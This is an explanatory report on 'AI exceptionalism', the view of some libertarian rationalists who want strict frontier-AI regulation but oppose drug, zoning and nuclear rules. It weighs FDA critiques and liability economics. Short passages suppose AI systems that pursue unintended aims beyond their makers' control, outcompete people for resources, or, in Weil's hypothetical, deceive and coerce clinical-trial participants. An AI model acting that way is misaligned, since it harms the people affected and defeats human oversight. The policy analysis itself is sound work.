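# AI exceptionalism: supporting strict AI regulation while opposing regulation elsewhere

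## What the position is and who holds it

AI exceptionalism is the view that governments should regulate advanced artificial intelligence strictly but leave most other industries much freer than they are now. Exceptionalists tend to believe that drug agencies, zoning boards and nuclear regulators do more harm than good, yet they call for licences, treaties or an outright halt for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of them come from the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and researchers around the San Francisco Bay Area and the web forum LessWrong, where many people have long combined libertarian politics with worry about AI.

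The phrase "AI exceptionalism" has two other uses. Legal scholars use it when discussing whether AI needs its own body of law or whether courts and agencies can apply existing law on contracts, accidents and product safety. Neither answer implies a view on regulation in other areas, such as building permits. Critics of the technology industry use the phrase for a nearly opposite complaint, that AI companies are exempt from regulation other businesses face, so a sandwich shop is inspected more than a firm training a frontier model. An exceptionalist in this report's sense may well agree with that comparison, but would also want less inspection of the sandwich shop.

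Outside AI, exceptionalists oppose a fairly standard set of regulations. The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological and industrial progress, lists reforms to local zoning, environmental permitting for infrastructure, nuclear licensing, the ban on supersonic passenger flight over land, and a drug approval process that takes roughly a decade and a billion dollars per drug.

Exceptionalists treat AI differently because they think it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Engineers build a modern AI system by training a very large network on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand its inner workings poorly. If such a system became better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering while pursuing an unintended aim, its makers might be unable to stop it.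 Some people worry more that AI systems will gradually outbid humans for work and resources until people own almost nothing. Estimates of the danger differ by orders of magnitude, even among those who study it.

Critics say exceptionalists are inconsistent because they have learned from drugs, nuclear reactors and housing that fear produces rules that do more harm than they prevent, yet they act on the same kind of fear about AI. The critics add that opponents of every earlier technology also had a reason to consider it a special case.

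### Four exceptionalists

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, stated both halves of the position in a March 2023 essay. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world but left it dependent on fossil fuels by driving up the cost of nuclear power. Alexander agreed and wrote that this pattern "typifies the modern age." He added his own examples, blaming research ethics boards for hundreds of thousands of deaths through delays to medical studies, and layers of review on new construction for homelessness and unaffordable rents.

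He then made an exception for AI. He argued that a particular project can be judged on its own features, even when it belongs to a class of things that usually turn out well. He also argued that building a technology that could destroy the world means risking everything at once, and "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great." He did not want AI abandoned for good, and called a world in which nobody ever tries to build it "pretty depressing".

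Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports making an exception of AI only if the caution can be confined to it. In 2023 he considered the idea that society has in effect one dial for progress, so that any call for caution about AI also slows housing, energy and medicine. He would prefer separate dials, but said that if there were only one, he would turn it up about as far as it goes, AI included, because a richer and calmer society would also make better decisions about AI. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* he rejected the single dial as a way to decide how much to worry. He argued that too little concern probably gets everyone killed, while too much could delay advanced AI for a long time and forfeit its everyday benefits.

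Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, once defended some aversion to people who dwell on the risks of technology. He wrote that societies have historically been too cautious, giving less weight to "the many silent deaths of regulation" than to a few visible deaths from its absence. His demand on AI is the most drastic of the four. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky replied with an article in Time magazine, carried on LessWrong as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would close the large clusters of graphics processors (the chips on which developers train AI), track every chip sold, and cap the computing power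 any one run could use, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more.

Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement drew the most attention. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He did not propose using nuclear weapons. Some of his defenders described this as an ordinary treaty backed by force, but that understates his proposal, because he would also use force against countries that had not signed the treaty.

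Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, fits the definition more loosely. He too wants states to enforce a global shutdown. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* expresses his general preference for markets and voluntary arrangements and explains how he came to set it aside, but it does not criticize drug agencies or zoning boards. Soares spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect governments to succeed on AI. When the research made little progress, he turned to states as a last resort, though he still doubted they would succeed.

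### Why a libertarian might ask for regulation

Libertarians object to regulation on two grounds, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Deontological libertarians think coercing peaceful people wrongs them, whatever the results. Consequentialist libertarians think regulation usually has bad results because it makes business and research more expensive, which slows technology and growth and often does more damage than the original problem.

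The second objection depends on the empirical claim that technological progress is good for people. For someone who expects one kind of progress to kill everyone, perhaps within one or a few decades, the delay that usually counts against regulation becomes a reason to support it. A consequentialist can therefore keep the entire case against zoning boards and use the same reasoning to argue for AI rules.

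A libertarian can make this argument without believing that mandatory tests would catch a hostile superintelligence, or that officials will work out which values an AI should have. They need to count on little more than delay, which rules often cause whatever their drafters intended. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The objection that governments tend to hinder what they regulate therefore doesn't answer the argument, because the libertarian wants them to hinder AI development.

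A better reply is that the danger is smaller than these libertarians think, so governments could make it worse. How much worse depends heavily on humanity's chance of survival without intervention. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, and a proposed measure has a nine in ten chance of reducing it to zero and a one in ten chance of raising it to 20 per cent. The measure would double the overall chance of survival to 2 per cent. But if the chance without intervention were 80 per cent, a measure that reduced it to zero nine times in ten would lower the overall chance to 10 per cent, even if it guaranteed survival the tenth time.

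Another reply is that regulation does delay AI, but the delay may make a good future less likely. For example, AI might arrive in ten years without regulation, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a good future. With regulation, it might arrive in twenty years, with a higher chance, 20 per cent, that someone can control it, but three out of four of those cases would end in dictatorship. Regulation would then make extinction less likely, but also reduce the chance of a good future from 10 per cent to 5. Anyone who finds these numbers plausible should oppose the regulation, by the same reasoning that led other libertarians to support it. The consequentialist argument is sound as far as it goes, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on a person's estimates.

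The possibility that AI might kill everyone does not automatically lead a deontological libertarian to support regulating it. That possibility does not by itself show that developers are violating anyone's rights now, and without a violation, coercing them is not justified. Soares tries to show that there is a violation by describing the imposition of risks that one could never pay for as "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". Even if that argument works for a sudden takeover, it may not apply to a slower one. As one reader told him, if AI systems simply outcompete people for every job and resource, a strict libertarian has to regard the outcome as fair.

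Some people have had the impression that libertarians who call for AI regulation are more pessimistic about AI than other advocates. Selection could explain at least part of this. Suppose people call for regulation when their pessimism about AI and their general comfort with regulation together exceed some threshold. Libertarians have very little of that comfort, so only the most pessimistic of them would reach the threshold, while liberals could reach it with milder worries. The pattern would then appear among advocates even if politics and pessimism were unrelated in the wider population, an effect statisticians call Berkson's bias. Others have replied that libertarians in the field seem more pessimistic even when those who oppose AI regulation are counted, but both sides were relying on their impressions of people they knew, and neither had survey data. Either way, a libertarian's call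 for AI regulation is good evidence of how worried that person is, but much weaker evidence that the worry is correct.

### What they ask governments to do

Governments have a few tools for dealing with a dangerous technology, and AI exceptionalists disagree about which to use. Liability applies after harm occurs. Injured people can sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. Insurers strengthen this effect because they profit when their customers have fewer accidents. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes how car insurers act as private regulators through driver training and devices that monitor driving.

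The remaining tools are forms of ex ante regulation, rules that apply before any harm occurs. Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety policy or test results but still let it release what it likes. Approval regulation is stricter. The company may not sell or use a product until an agency has judged the evidence about it, as happens with new medicines. A moratorium bans the activity for a set period or indefinitely. Nonproliferation means stopping a dangerous capability from spreading by controlling its materials, equipment and knowledge. For AI, the obvious thing to control is advanced chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. A government can combine these tools. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) reports on a debate whose participants roughly agreed that a successful pause would ban models above some level of training compute, perhaps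 with an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration supervising the rest.

Alexander's near-term requests are much milder than that. He set them out in November 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, using California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as models. The largest developers would publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. They would not retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also test whether their systems can attack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if they can. He guessed that the tests would cost about $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time and delay would bring the full burden nearer to 1 per cent of training costs. The requests he expected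 to come next, outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent. These are one blogger's rough figures, but if they are close, "strict" overstates this part of the programme.

Alexander is also open to far more regulation, provided that rivals accept it too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, from spring 2026, he complained that arguments about a pause rarely get past the false claim that one country would have to stop alone, though he granted that good objections exist. That July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal named Plan A. Alexander presented it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a wish list, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier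 AI jointly. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit rapid, automated acceleration of AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Frontier developers would have to make their research transparent, several companies in several countries would stay at comparable levels, and computing power added under the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), vouched for its authors' forecasting record.

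Under Plan A, AI development would continue slowly and in the open, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want it to stop. The moratorium Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 had no end date. On Jim Rutt's podcast (*EP 327*), Soares discussed banning the race to superintelligence in a conversation about the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

An exceptionalist may also support only some AI regulation. Alexander dislikes Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination and to offer appeals. He objects to it much as he objects to housing review, because it burdens small organisations with fear and paperwork. His view of such laws is close to that of Dean Ball, a policy writer who says in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, "I oppose literally almost all AI regulation." Yet Ball has drafted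 a federal bill that, by Alexander's account, covers much the same ground as the California and New York measures. An exceptionalist and a near-total opponent of AI regulation therefore disagree little about disclosure, and their serious disagreements begin with licences, treaties and halts.

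## The case against drug approval agencies

Exceptionalists usually cite drug approval as their example when explaining why they distrust licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges whether new drugs are safe and effective, is the best-known approval regulator, and rationalists criticize it more than any other agency.

### Two ways to be wrong

A drug approval agency can err by approving a drug that is harmful or useless, or by delaying or refusing one that works. Requiring stronger evidence makes the first error rarer but the second more common. More data would reduce both errors, but collecting it takes years while patients wait.

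The victims of a bad approval are easy to find because they took a particular drug and their doctors can report what happened. Someone who dies of heart failure two years before a good heart drug arrives is recorded as a death from heart failure. If the company dropped the drug because trials cost too much, nobody will ever connect the death to that decision. Alexander writes in his 2021 essay *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab* that the public will want officials punished over an unsafe drug, but hardly anyone notices when a lifesaving one comes late. He thinks most FDA staff are clever people doing what voters and politicians reward.

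Suppose companies have finished early trials of ten drugs. Nine work, and each would save 5,000 lives a year. The tenth would kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed and stopped using it. An agency demands two more years of trials for all ten and catches the dangerous one. This prevents 2,000 deaths, but the two-year delay to the nine good drugs leads to 9 × 2 × 5,000 = 90,000 deaths.

If only one of the ten drugs works and each of the other nine would kill 2,000 people, the same two-year delay would lead to 10,000 deaths and prevent 18,000. Most drugs that companies begin testing in people fail, so critics who count only the delay to drugs that eventually won approval leave out much of what the trials were for. Defenders' estimates are also incomplete, because they cannot count the drugs that companies never developed. The net effect of the delay depends heavily on how good the average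 candidate drug is when the agency asks for more evidence.

### Fish oil for infants

Rationalists most often cite the delay in approving Omegaven. Some newborns cannot absorb food, so doctors feed them through a vein. For decades, the standard fluid in the United States contained fat from soybean oil. Many babies who depended on it developed liver disease, and some died or needed a transplant. Omegaven, made by Fresenius Kabi, uses fish oil instead. It was approved in Germany, but the company could not market it in the United States until 2018.

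Yudkowsky made these babies the central example in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Of 42 babies with liver disease who received fish oil, three died and one needed a transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. Yudkowsky blamed both the FDA and a research system in which nobody would gain much from running the large trial that might have convinced other doctors.

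Alexander's 2021 version was harsher. He wrote that everyone knew how to prevent the liver damage and that the state had caused twenty years of needless injury and death. After a reader questioned this, he went back to an account by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did the most to get the fluid approved, and published corrections in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*.

Gura (2020) recounts her own part in this history in *The Power of Networking and Lessons Learned From Omegaven*. In 2002 she needed a soy-free fluid for a child with an allergy, and the FDA let her import Omegaven within 48 hours. Her colleague Mark Puder tried the leftovers on laboratory animals and found that the animals did not develop the liver disease. The pair wrote almost twenty grant proposals, but reviewers kept replying that fats were not the cause. Fresenius would not pay for the research either. In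 2004 a baby with no other options received the fluid and recovered. The FDA then allowed more patients to receive it and funded a small study. Fresenius did not apply for approval until 2012, after Gura's team had campaigned in the press against its reluctance.

Kevin Drum, a political blogger, read the same account and concluded that funders, journals, other doctors and the manufacturer had all failed Gura, while the FDA had helped her. The agency had taken six years from application to approval, not twenty. Drum saw the story as typical of the exaggerated tales about the FDA that a set of libertarian bloggers pass around.

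In his reply, *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story*, Alexander cut his estimate of the delay to between five and ten years. But he argued that Drum had defended the agency's staff, while the complaint was about the rule they enforce. He imagined that every journalist needed approval from a "False Data Administration" before publishing, and that approval took ten years and cost $100 million. The officials might be kind and competent, and a reporter who discovered lead in a city's water might thank them warmly, but children would have drunk the water for a decade. Alexander thought Fresenius waited so long to seek approval because the disease was rare, the fluid was cheap and approval was expensive.

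This is a good answer to Drum, but the evidence for the fluid was also weaker than "everyone knew" suggests. The 49 babies on soybean oil were earlier patients, not a randomised control group, and other care may have improved since. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates*, a 2021 review, notes that doctors in many of the studies gave soybean oil at three times the dose of fish oil, so some of the benefit may have come from giving less fat. FDA staff wrote in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) that the two studies they reviewed could not show that Omegaven was better than the older fluid or even as good. The agency approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the liver disease.

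Other evidence favours fish oil. *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which the disease reversed in 75 per cent of infants given fish oil and 6 per cent of those who stayed on soybean oil, though the doses were again unequal. The review still does not recommend fish oil for patients without the disease.

The claim that only one American hospital could supply Omegaven was wrong. Texas Children's, in *Texas Children’s leads effort to get lifesaving drug approved by FDA* (2018), reported giving it to babies for over a decade under compassionate-use rules, which let doctors treat patients with unapproved drugs. Omegaven probably saved lives, and the cost of approval probably kept it from some babies who needed it. Alexander puts the preventable deaths at hundreds to thousands but gives no calculation.

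### Measuring the cost of delay

Economists have tried to estimate the losses across many drugs. They usually start from 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. Since 1938, companies had only had to show safety. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe deformities in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, and a test of effectiveness would not have screened it out, because it worked as a sedative.

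Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, fitted a statistical model to the years before 1962 and used it to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the FDA, the model predicted 41 drugs with new active ingredients a year. Peltzman counted about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

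A fall like that would do no harm if the missing drugs were worthless, so Peltzman used expert ratings of drugs to estimate their value. He found that patients had lost far more by going without effective drugs than they had saved by not buying ineffective ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. That loss is substantial, but it sounds much milder than the death tolls in rationalist essays, partly because he measured value to consumers and not lives. His method also does not separate the law's effects from those of anything else that changed around 1962, and other economists suggested rival causes, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries.

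Comparisons with Britain avoid some of this difficulty. A 1979 article in *Regulation*, a magazine now archived by the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It also criticized the FDA for approving only two drugs for irregular heartbeat from 1962 to 1975. Later evidence weakened the second criticism. In the 1980s, doctors gave newer heart rhythm drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular beats. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

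Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict the statistical test for a drug should be. The conventional standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. They weighted the harm of each error by the severity of the disease and looked for the threshold that minimised total harm. In their working paper, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9 per cent, so the usual standard was far too strict, but for prostate cancer it was too lenient. Alexander takes the study to show that the FDA is much too cautious overall. The results for these two cancers support only the narrower claim that regulators should accept more risk for deadly diseases with no good treatment.

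### Covid tests and vaccines

Critics cite Covid-19 testing as a larger example. Early in 2020 several American laboratories had tests ready, but once the government declared a public health emergency they needed the FDA's authorisation to use them. By Alexander's account, applicants had to check their tests against virus samples that few laboratories could obtain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out an authorised kit with a faulty component, and laboratories could not simply substitute their own. According to his figures, the United States had run 459 tests by 1 March and South Korea had run 65,000.

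The head of the FDA defended the policy by arguing that false results can seriously damage public health. The faulty kit partly supports him, because it shows that bad tests do occur. But this one came through the official channel, and the rules then slowed its replacement. It is harder to say how many people died because of the delay, since South Korea also traced contacts far more effectively than the United States.

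Both critics and defenders of drug approval agencies can claim the success of the Covid vaccines. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for both health and the wider economy. Alexander thinks even this approval was too slow and that the delay led to thousands of deaths. Defenders reply that people knew the vaccines worked only because the manufacturers had first run randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

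### Proposed reforms

Some critics would keep the approval requirement but let companies meet it with approval from a trusted foreign agency. The economist Alex Tabarrok has promoted this proposal, known as reciprocity, for years. Under it, German approval would have been enough to sell Omegaven in the United States. The worry is that foreign agencies' mistakes could then reach American patients. In 1960, when European governments screened medicines far less, such a rule would have allowed thalidomide to be sold in the United States.

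Alexander wants to separate the effects of FDA approval, which now makes a drug legal, pressures insurers to pay for it and stakes the agency's reputation on it. Its 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that cost $50,000 a year, had all three effects despite poor evidence that the drug helped patients. He suggests grading approval from one star to five. Leading specialists might prescribe a two-star drug, while insurers would have to cover only five-star drugs.

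Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, goes further and would limit the FDA's mandatory authority to labelling. He would make its efficacy testing non-binding, so that patients could buy a drug the agency had not found effective. He did not propose changing safety testing, though he said he could have argued against that too. Doctors already do something similar when they prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use. Alexander gives patients with insomnia a $10-a-month antidepressant instead of a $250 sleeping pill with the same active ingredient, although the FDA has approved only the expensive one for sleep. Tabarrok's plan is harder to apply to treatments like chemotherapy, which are considered safe only relative to their benefits.

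The FDA has begun a smaller reform of its own, with draft guidance on Bayesian methods that would let companies combine a new trial's data with evidence from earlier ones. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the agency issued such guidance for medical devices in 2010 but held back on drugs until now.

### What approval provides

The best defence of drug approval is that it gets companies to find out whether their drugs work. A trial produces knowledge that every doctor can use, including those who paid nothing for it, so a free market will tend to supply too few trials. The seller may also prefer not to know whether its drug works. Doctors cannot easily find out by watching their own patients. The heart drugs stopped the irregular beats, and only comparison with a control group revealed the extra deaths.

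Early access can also make a trial impossible. By Alexander's own account, the Boston team became so sure of Omegaven that they thought it unethical to give other babies the old fluid for comparison. Tabarrok's plan would still allow trials, and governments could pay for them directly. But if a drug can be sold without a trial, the company has less reason to run one and patients have less reason to join one in which they might get a placebo.

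Approval also supports trust. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, traced in *Reputation and Power* (2010) how the FDA came to draw much of its influence from its reputation among doctors and companies, and how its demands shaped the modern clinical trial. Doctors will prescribe an unfamiliar drug partly because they trust the agency that approved it. Alexander argued in *Fish* (2014) that a doctor who prescribes an approved version of fish oil has a defence if a patient sues, while one who recommends fish oil from a health food shop does not. He credited the manufacturer with providing a real service by getting it approved. However, a voluntary seal of approval might provide much of the same reassurance, so trust is a better argument for certifying drugs than for banning uncertified ones.

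### Why drugs are a favourable case for critics

The critics' argument relies on several features of medicines. The person who runs the risk usually hopes to benefit and has agreed to it, or a parent has agreed for them. The harm is limited and falls mostly on those who take the drug. Doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug, and its maker can take it off the market, as Biogen did with aducanumab in 2024. There are exceptions even in medicine, such as overuse of antibiotics, which breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But these features hold well enough that deaths from the dangerous drug in the example above stop at 2,000. Anyone who extends the critique to the approval of AI models has to estimate a comparable limit on the deaths a dangerous model could cause, and give a reason to expect that someone could stop the harm there.

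## Harm to others that no developer could pay for

Exceptionalists who want to restrict AI without giving up libertarian principles usually start from the rule that nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without getting their agreement or compensating them. Most libertarians accept some form of this rule, which forbids poisoning a neighbour's well but doesn't support zoning boards. Exceptionalists then claim that companies developing frontier AI impose such a risk on everyone alive, without their agreement or the means to compensate them. They conclude that others may stop the companies or make them pay.

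The factual claim depends on the disputed likelihood of a catastrophe. The moral rule is also open to dispute, because it treats imposing a risk as a wrong even if no harm results. Some libertarians would rather wait for actual harm and let the victims sue. That policy is reasonable for most accidents, but it cannot work if the accident kills all the victims.

### Apocalypse insurance

Soares gives the fullest version of the argument in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. He imagines a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust and endangers your child. You could hire mercenaries to close the factory, but the owner could hire more. The usual libertarian answer is to bill the owner for the damage. Economists call this internalising an externality (a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction). If the dust does great harm, the bill will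 be large, and the owner will look for another metal or a way to contain the dust.

Charging an owner for damage doesn't work when the damage exceeds what the owner has. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they invested, so if a company with $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its victims bear the other $9 billion. Soares calls limited liability a subsidy to risk and would use insurance to cover the shortfall. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average, one of them will cause it, so the group can cover the loss if everyone pays in a tenth of their wealth.

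Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction. The insurer would never have to pay a claim, so even a reckless developer could buy full coverage for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger before they are allowed to take the risk. He compares this to airlines, which could in principle pay householders a tiny sum for the tiny chance of a plane crashing into their homes, leaving both sides better off. An AI developer's premium would be its probability of destroying the world multiplied by the value of everything humanity would lose, including its future. Safer conduct would reduce the premium, and the developer could borrow against its expected success to pay it.

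Soares would rather have people refuse to trade with a developer that had not paid. He doubts that anyone can organise this, so he supports action by states instead, since they already exist and have cooperated over nuclear weapons. When readers complained that the insurance scheme was vague, he replied that he was stating a principle, not proposing a policy. The principle may well be right, but it does not show that a shutdown by states is the best way to apply it.

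### Firms that cannot pay

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out much of the relevant economics in the 1980s. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four factors that determine whether liability or regulation in advance controls a danger better: whether the authorities or the people taking the risk know more about it, whether the people taking the risk could pay for all the harm, whether they might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

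The inability to pay matters most for AI. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the damage they may cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. An electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety. Such people and firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he could otherwise leave to his victims.

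*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models why the threat of being sued may not make a firm careful enough. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a firm with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. These two sums are the same only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full. In the model, regulation alone works best if q or y is low enough. If both are higher, but victims still may not sue or be paid in full, society should use both regulation and liability.

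In the case of extinction, y is tiny compared with h, and q is zero because no plaintiff or court would survive.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that each life is valued at only $1 million, roughly a tenth of what US agencies use. The expected harm is 0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million, or $80 trillion. A developer with $1 trillion in assets cannot lose more than that, so even if courts survived, its expected liability would be 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is one eight-thousandth of the expected harm. A $20 billion safety measure that halved the risk would prevent $40 trillion of expected harm but save the developer only $5 billion in expected liability, so a developer that cared only about liability would not pay for it.

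Real developers have another reason to be careful, since they would die too. But this leads them to weigh their own lives, and perhaps their families', against the chance of enormous wealth, without making them count the other 8 billion people.

Knowledge, another of Shavell's conditions, favours liability. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules can also require only precautions that already exist, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions. This argument is strong when applied to smaller disasters. A large developer could pay for a $5 billion cyberattack, and probably knows better than any official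 how to prevent one. The argument is much weaker when applied to extinction, because the developer's knowledge is of little use if it has almost no financial reason to act on it.

### Consent

Shavell includes drugs with harmful side effects among the products that could bankrupt even large enterprises, so the inability to pay does not by itself separate AI from drugs. The more important difference is consent. A patient who takes an unproven drug has chosen a risk that falls mostly on her, so an agency that forbids the sale overrides her judgement about her own life. Someone who refuses to use AI is just as exposed to the risk of extinction from AI as everyone else. A libertarian can therefore oppose the drug agency and support restrictions on AI developers under the same rule.

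The rule leaves much AI regulation unsupported. Someone who relies on a chatbot for tax advice has chosen that risk, much as a patient does, and the risk is unrelated to extinction. The rule also applies to dangers other than AI, which causes some trouble for exceptionalists. They want to cut back nuclear regulation, but Shavell's main example of a judgment-proof firm is the owner of a nuclear plant. Weil replies that engineers know how to make reactors safe, while no rules short of a global ban on AI above some level of capability would ensure that AI is safe. If he is right, exceptionalists can justify treating the two differently, but they have to appeal to facts about each technology rather than to consent.

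### Setting the price

Many critics object that nobody can price the risk. One reader of Soares's post took a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and spread the payments over 77 years. On those assumptions, AI companies would together owe about $100 billion a year, whereas the illustration above gives $80 trillion for a single model. It is hard to defend a premium as fair when it varies this much with its assumptions.

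*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) points out that under liability the state doesn't normally have to estimate expected harm, because injurers pay only for harm that occurs. Apocalypse insurance loses this advantage because it resembles a tax based on somebody's forecast. Another reader objected that officials with that much discretion could use it against activities that a free society should allow. Soares suggests that prediction markets might supply the forecast, but nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on extinction, just as nobody could collect on an insurance policy against it.

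Weil would have courts respond to a near miss by awarding punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. These are payments beyond the victim's own loss that are meant to deter. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that comes to $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of compensation for their own harm. The court would know how the system had failed, unlike an agency judging it beforehand.

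This award makes the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm only if every such system has a near miss that ends in court. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million. For the 1 per cent risk of extinction in the illustration, the award would be $80 trillion, so the developer would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if small failures are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. He also wants to require developers to carry insurance, with coverage that rises with their models' capabilities. This would give insurers, who are more cautious, a say in developers' decisions, but Shavell warned that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful when insurers cannot observe their precautions.

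Weil's best answer to the objection is that every AI policy depends on some estimate of the danger. Letting developers go ahead without paying, for example, makes sense only if the expected harm is small or the benefits to others outweigh it.

### Benefits to strangers

Developers may also bring large benefits, such as new medicines, to people who never pay them. If developers must pay for the harm they might do to outsiders, it seems fair to credit them with the good they might do as well. Suppose the model in the illustration has a 99 per cent chance of making each person $20,000 better off. If a life is valued at $1 million, the average person gains $19,800 in expected benefits and loses $10,000 in expected harm. A consequentialist who accepted those figures should let the developer proceed.

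Someone who relies on rights can reply that a benefit doesn't replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation is likely to help. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, finds a similar principle in accident law. People who seek a purely private benefit are liable for exposing others to a nonreciprocal risk, one that the victims don't impose in return, however valuable the benefit. According to the article, different rules apply when the benefit is public, and AI developers would certainly claim that their work benefits the public.

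Soares's scheme also has trouble accounting for benefits. He considered letting developers pay with part of the value they expect to create. The reader who calculated the $100 billion premium pointed out that OpenAI could then cover it by promising humanity 91 per cent of the universe instead of 90, and otherwise continue as before. But if developers cannot pay this way, the premium might prevent a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a perfect future. Weil would charge developers for risks and subsidise benefits separately, which is tidier but would require the state to estimate both.

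### How much risk is too much

Every driver puts strangers at some risk, so the rule against imposing risk needs a threshold. By that reader's figures, anyone with more than a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. Libertarians disagree about where to draw the line. Another reply to *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who allowed force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct" because vague future threats could excuse any tyranny. The risk from AI probably does not meet that standard. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised this school for not explaining how large a risk must be to count as aggression.

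Rothbard's standard looks too strict for some cases. If your neighbour stacked dynamite beside your house and laid a fuse, most people would think you could stop him before he lit it, even if he insisted it was only for show. They would probably say the same if he were breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home out of scientific curiosity, with no wish to hurt anyone.

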